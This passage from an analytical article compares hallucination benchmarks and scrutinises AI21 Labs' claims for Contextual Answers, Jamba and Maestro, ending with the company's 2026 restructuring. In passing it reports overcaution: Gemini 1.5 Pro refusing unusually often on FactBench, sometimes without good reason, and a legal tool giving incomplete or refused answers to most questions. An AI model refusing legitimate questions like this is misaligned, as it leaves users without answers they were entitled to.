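Two papers from mid-2026 continue this work. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) reduced the influence of layers that reversed the direction of earlier predictions. This raised LLaMA3-8B from 57.8% to 58.7% on Wiki-FACTOR and from 67.5% to 68.6% on News-FACTOR. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) changed how DoLa chooses its early layer. Their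 best variant raised Mistral-7B from 60.6% to 64.5% on Wiki-FACTOR, about the same as DoLa's 64.6%.

DoLa itself looks less dependable in these newer experiments. In Li and colleagues' tests, it lowered LLaMA3-8B's Wiki-FACTOR accuracy to 54.5%. Sakai and colleagues, who ran LLaMA-65B at reduced numerical precision, found that DoLa lowered that model's accuracy on the same benchmark from 72.1% to 70.4%.

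The table gives scores for the unmodified models.

| Model | Wiki-FACTOR | News-FACTOR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 57.7% | 68.1% | Muhlgay and colleagues |
| LLaMA-7B | 58.6% | 58.3% | Chuang and colleagues |
| LLaMA-65B | 72.2% | 63.6% | Chuang and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-7B | 58.7% | 72.2% | Kai and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-7B | 55.8% | 64.8% | Li and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | 60.6% | 75.9% | Sakai and colleagues |
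| Gemma-7B | 60.5% | 74.0% | Sakai and colleagues |
| LLaMA3-8B | 57.8% | 67.5% | Li and colleagues |

These numbers are hard to compare across papers. The two News-FACTOR scores for LLaMA2-7B differ by 7.4 points, more than most of the gains these papers report for their methods. Small differences in how the programs format, shorten or score the text may be responsible. Comparisons within one paper are much safer because the same program scored every model.

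Another difficulty is that later models may have trained on the test documents. LLaMA trained on Wikipedia and may well have seen the original Wiki-FACTOR sentences. Newer models may also have trained on the Reuters articles in News-FACTOR, or on other reports of the same events. This could explain why Mistral-7B scored almost 18 points higher than LLaMA-7B on news but only two points higher on Wikipedia.

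None of the models in the table is close to the current state of the art. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that commercial chatbots correctly answered 88.1% of questions about each day's news, and that the best four exceeded 90%. Those percentages come from a different kind of test and can't be compared with FACTOR scores, but they show how little we can learn from the FACTOR results about the services people use now.

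### Checking text that models write

Besides the flaws in some completions, Muhlgay and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits text in which nearly every sentence states a fact. They designed the prompts for Wikipedia, so other kinds of document may need new prompts and a different way of choosing sentences. A company applying FACTOR to its contracts or support tickets would therefore have to check the items it produces by hand. The researchers also say that automatic tests may not be enough for sensitive uses, which require human evaluation.

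The FACTOR paper argues that FACTOR and fact-checking of generated text complement each other. This is a fair answer to the objection that FACTOR doesn't test what a model writes, provided that people run both. Fact-checking can catch a false statement that nobody thought to include in a test.

Newer tests have mostly followed the fact-checking approach. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 prompts, across 150 topics, that often led models to make factual errors in real conversations with users. Its program searches the web for evidence about each part of a model's response, then labels that part supported, unsupported or undecidable. This method works on commercial models because it needs only the text they produce.

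On FactBench, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did no better than the version with 70 billion, whereas larger models generally did better on FACTOR. Gemini 1.5 Pro also refused unusually often on FactBench, sometimes without good reason. FACTOR can't detect refusals because the model never writes a response.

Testers may now be able to combine the two approaches by automating the human annotation study. A tester would choose the fact, let the model continue the document, and have a second model compare the continuation with the original sentence. Chandak and colleagues found that even small recent models, when given the correct answer, grade short answers almost as reliably as people do. The main obstacle is that more than half of the continuations in the FACTOR study did not mention the fact being tested, so the tester would need many attempts per item or a more direct prompt.

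## What did AI21 Labs promise businesses about hallucination, and what evidence supports it?

AI21 Labs launched Contextual Answers on 19 July 2023, the same month its researchers published FACTOR. The product answered questions from a customer's own documents, such as a help centre or technical manuals. MarTech Series' copy of the press release, *AI21 Labs Brings Generative AI to the Enterprise*, has a headline that says the engine "Eliminates Hallucinations". The copy that credits AI21 Labs (2023) has a milder headline, so MarTech Series may have written its own. But the text under both headlines makes nearly as strong a claim, describing the product as "engineered to only return fully accurate, relevant answers" and as "preventing hallucinations".

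The news site SiliconANGLE repeated the promise in even stronger terms, writing in *AI21 Labs announces a plug-and-play tool that promises to fix AI hallucinations* (2023) that the tool would "forever banish the plague of AI hallucinations".

A later product page, AI21 Labs' *Question Answering AI That's Grounded in Your Organization's Knowledge*, claims only that Contextual Answers "minimizes" hallucinations. That word sets no limit on how many remain, so the claim is much easier to defend than the claim to eliminate them, which a single hallucination would disprove. The page still calls the answers "grounded, truthful and correct".

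That wording doesn't distinguish factuality from groundedness. The shop chatbot that quotes last year's refund policy would meet the promise that answers come entirely from company data, but it would still mislead the customer.

### How Contextual Answers worked

Contextual Answers was a form of retrieval augmentation sold as a finished service:

1. The customer uploaded documents.
2. A user asked a question in ordinary language.
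3. The system searched the documents for relevant passages.
4. A language model wrote an answer from those passages.
5. If the documents held no answer, the system was supposed to say so instead of guessing.

The last step was the main safeguard against invented answers. The product was meant to decline where a general chatbot can fall back on what it learned in training.

The system could still make errors. The search might miss the right page, and the system would then wrongly report that there was no answer. It might also find a similar page about a different product. Even with the right passage, the model might misinterpret it, and with the wrong one, it might give an answer the passage didn't support. The press release said that customers could upload hundreds of millions of documents, and a collection that large would probably contain many passages that look relevant but aren't.

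### The company's own comparison

AI21 tested part of this design in *AI21’s Contextual Answers Outperforms Leading Foundation Models on Question Answering Tasks*, which compares Contextual Answers with Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B. The test used 1,000 random examples from SQuAD 2.0, a public dataset of questions about short Wikipedia passages. In half of the examples, the passage did not contain the answer.

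One of AI21's three metrics, "output accuracy", covered all the questions and used SQuAD 2.0's standard automatic scoring, which compares a model's answer with a short reference answer. This scoring favours a product built for short answers over a chat model, even if both are equally correct. Suppose the reference is "14 days" and a model writes "You can return it within 14 days of purchase." The answer is right, but it fails the exact-match test and gets only 36% for word overlap.

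"Context integrity" is the metric closest to hallucination. It measures how well a system recognises unanswerable questions:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{unanswerable questions declined}}{\text{all questions declined}}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{unanswerable questions declined}}{\text{all unanswerable questions}}$$

Suppose a system declines 450 of the 500 unanswerable questions and 50 answerable ones. Its precision and recall are both 90%, but it has answered 50 questions that the passage didn't answer. The metric also doesn't count wrong answers to answerable questions, which are hallucinations too if the passage doesn't support them.

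AI21's staff directly influenced this score. They had instructed the general models to return a set phrase when there was no answer, but the models often worded their refusals differently, and the staff needed "extensive manual work" to find them all. Any refusal they missed would have counted as a competitor's hallucination.

The third metric, "answer relevance", came from RAGAS, an open-source testing package. It gives higher scores to answers that stick to the question. AI21 stated that the metric measures relevance, not accuracy, so a false answer can score well.

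According to AI21, Contextual Answers did best on all three. The company presented the results as charts and gave no figures in its text for the size of the lead or the remaining errors.

The test used a public dataset and a random sample, and including unanswerable questions was the right way to test the product's main safeguard. But every SQuAD question comes with a short passage, so the test is weak evidence of how well the product would search a large collection of company files. AI21 also chose the competitors and wrote their prompts, and it left out Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model in that family. At best, the comparison is evidence that the product hallucinates less than certain other models on short passages, not that AI21 has eliminated hallucination.

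AI21 did not use FACTOR in this comparison, and the FACTOR paper tested only models from other developers. FACTOR would have been a poor test of Contextual Answers because it can't detect refusals. It would suit the Jamba models better because AI21 released their weights for download, so an outsider could obtain the probabilities that FACTOR needs.

### An independent test of similar products

The best independent evidence on promises like these comes from tests of legal research tools. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three that search a database before answering. None was an AI21 product, but their makers had promised much the same thing. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

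The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so that they couldn't pick questions according to the results. 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 were about simple facts of cases, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers reviewed the answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims.

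The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. This was better than GPT-4 without a search system, which fits the gains from retrieval that Ram and colleagues found on factual questions. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly supported answers to 65% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research to 42%. Ask Practical Law AI, the other Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. But it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, meaning that it refused, did not address the question or cited no sources. Because a tool can lower its hallucination rate partly by answering fewer questions, a buyer needs to see both that rate and the share of incomplete answers.

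Some errors involved real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case by a different judge. In another answer, it relied on a real decision that described *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had since overruled. This is a more serious version of the outdated handbook problem. The citation makes the error harder to notice, because the user has to read the source and know that the law has changed.

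These rates don't apply directly to Contextual Answers. Legal questions often require several documents and may have no settled answer, whereas "How do I file a lost employee card?", an example from AI21's press release, probably needs only one page. The researchers also chose some questions to expose known weaknesses. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. Still, the study is strong evidence that adding a search step did not eliminate hallucination in products of the same period, and AI21 had listed legal services among the uses of its own product.

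### Jamba's long context and grounding

With Jamba, AI21 put more emphasis on the context window, which is the amount of text a model can read at once. Jamba 1.6, released in March 2025, had a window of 256,000 tokens, or up to 800 pages according to Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors. A program can give such a model a whole contract instead of a few passages picked out by a search system. This removes the risk that the search will miss a relevant page, but the model can still overlook or misread it.

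AI21 Labs (2025) said in its release notes that Jamba 1.6 beat leading open models from Cohere, Meta and Mistral on tests of retrieval augmentation and questions about long documents. Contrary Research, whose charts come from AI21, lists FinanceBench, which uses financial filings, among these tests. In the July 2025 release notes for Jamba 1.7, AI21 advertised "Enhanced Grounding" and "more complete and accurate responses" but gave no measurements.

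Contrary Research quotes a stronger claim from Shoham: "We're talking about almost zero errors." He added that AI21 had come across "almost nothing bizarre" at organisations using Jamba. That is a weak test of accuracy, because a wrong account balance can look ordinary. His example was One Zero, a digital bank that Shashua also founded, so it was hardly an independent customer.

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) provides outside figures for Jamba. It measures how often models add unsupported statements when they summarise a short document. Vectara gave each model 1,000 documents, mostly news articles, and told it to use only the facts in them. Vectara then used its own detection model to check the summaries, and calculated scores from the 831 documents that every model had summarised. The scores below are from the version of 29 April 2025.

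| Model | Hallucination rate | Share of documents it summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 1.5% | 100.0% |
| AI21 Jamba 1.6 Large | 2.3% | 99.9% |
| AI21 Jamba 1.5 Mini | 2.9% | 95.6% |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 4.1% | 100.0% |
| Cohere Command A | 4.5% | 100.0% |
| AI21 Jamba 1.6 Mini | 4.6% | 100.0% |

Jamba 1.6 Large made unsupported statements in about 19 of the 831 summaries, fewer than any model on the list from Cohere, Meta or Mistral. This outside result supports AI21's claim against the competitors it had named. But 26 models had lower rates, and some of them were also open. GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had a rate of 1.3%.

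The small Jamba model's hallucination rate rose from 2.9% to 4.6% between versions, or from about 24 summaries to 38, although chance may explain part of the difference.

The leaderboard also helps in judging AI21's earlier comparison, because it includes four of the five competitors. GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.7%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 1.9%, Claude 3 Sonnet 16.3% and Mixtral 8x7B 20.1%. Summarising is a different task from answering questions, but if the models differed this much on SQuAD too, beating GPT-4 Turbo would have been far more impressive than beating Mixtral. AI21 didn't give its margins in figures, so a customer couldn't judge how impressive the result was.

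Vectara's test uses short news articles, so it doesn't test Jamba's main selling point, a context window of 256,000 tokens. The judge is an automatic system that makes mistakes, and Vectara sells retrieval software and ranks its own model on the leaderboard. The April 2025 scores also predate Jamba 1.7, so they can't confirm its "enhanced" grounding. Vectara says it has since introduced a larger and harder test. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict their sources, even when those sources are relevant.

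### Maestro

In March 2025, AI21 announced Maestro, a system that manages language models, including those of other companies. A user states a task and a list of requirements, such as a format, a tone or a limit on sources. Maestro divides the task into steps, checks the results against the requirements and revises them if they fall short. It returns the output with a score for each requirement and a note of any it did not meet. It also keeps a log of the steps, which an employee can inspect.

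This approach to hallucination is more modest than the promise of 2023, since it assumes that models will make mistakes and tries to catch them. AI21 Labs still claimed in *AI21 Introduces Maestro, the World’s First AI Planning and Orchestration System* (2025) that Maestro could make GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 "up to 50%" more accurate on complex tasks with many requirements. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the figure came from internal tests, and that OpenAI's o3-mini could answer more than 95% of prompts correctly with Maestro.

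Contrary Research gives more detailed figures, again from AI21. They are for IFEval, as Learn Prompting's *AI21 Labs Introduced Maestro* makes clear for GPT-4o.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with Maestro | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 91.9% | 15% to 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 88% | 95.2% | 12% to 4.8% |

These gains are useful, but they are only about seven percentage points. A model that starts at 85% can't become 50% more accurate, since that would take it past 100%. The "up to 50%" figure must therefore refer to harder tasks with lower starting scores, or to a different way of calculating the improvement.

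IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as writing more than 400 words or using a certain keyword three times. It doesn't test for hallucination either, so an essay full of false statements could get full marks. FRAMES is more relevant because its questions require a system to find and combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Maestro scored 75% on FRAMES, compared with 69% for OpenAI's Assistants API, a competing service, but still got one answer in four wrong.

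Shoham set a higher standard for businesses when he said in Globes' *Yoav Shoham* that being brilliant in 95% of cases is not enough if the other 5% are nonsense. None of the published Maestro figures shows a system that clearly meets that standard.

Maestro's checks are also only as good as whatever performs them. A program can count words reliably, but checking that a statement is accurate requires good evidence and a judge that can weigh it. According to Plushcap (2026), a site that summarises company blogs, AI21 reported an experiment on programming tasks in which a language model acting as judge within Maestro preferred neat solutions that resembled the reference answers to less polished ones that worked. A judge with a similar preference in factual work might approve a well-written false answer.

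Maestro became generally available in July 2025 with both requirement checking and document search, but according to its release notes, AI21 didn't announce support for using the two together until 18 September. Before then, customers apparently couldn't apply the checks to answers drawn from their own files, where a business worried about hallucination would most want them.

### The 2026 restructuring

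In May 2026, AI21 cut 110 of its 180 jobs, stopped selling language models and focused on Maestro. Calcalist reported that the company would stop developing Jamba, while Globes' *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* said that the remaining staff would continue to improve the models' algorithms. Both may be right, since AI21 could continue its research without developing another Jamba for sale.

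AI21 now describes Maestro mainly as a way to balance the quality, cost and response time of AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out multi-step tasks. Maestro predicts the cost and likelihood of success of each combination of models and tools, then runs simulations to find the best one. AI21 still promotes reliability, but as something customers can now weigh against cost and response time, which is very different from offering an engine that returns only fully accurate answers.

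AI21 said developments in AI had forced it to re-examine all its activities, and that selling models was "not a sufficient source of income". It had earlier blamed some of its difficulty raising money on the war in Israel. It also announced Maestro contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, including one with the cloud company Nebius. Calcalist's sources described the Nebius deal as payment for AI21's engineers, who would move to Nebius. AI21 denied that it had been sold and called the deal a commercial partnership. In July, Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years* reported that Shashua planned to leave both the company and its board.

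Critics quoted by Calcalist said AI21's focus on specialised, reliable systems reflected Shashua's habit of trying to educate the market instead of adapting to it. Calcalist itself pointed to high costs, a small home market and too many lines of business, including the writing assistant Wordtune. It put AI21's annual revenue at under $50 million for several years. Cohere, which also sells mainly to businesses, had a reported annual revenue rate of about $200 million, so AI21 won too few of the business customers available.

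None of this shows that AI21's products hallucinated more than the company claimed. Customers also choose a model for its price and general ability. An executive at Latitude, a games company that used AI21 for most of its premium models, told Contrary Research that he was largely satisfied with AI21's models. But he said they lagged behind OpenAI's and that OpenAI was "significantly cheaper".
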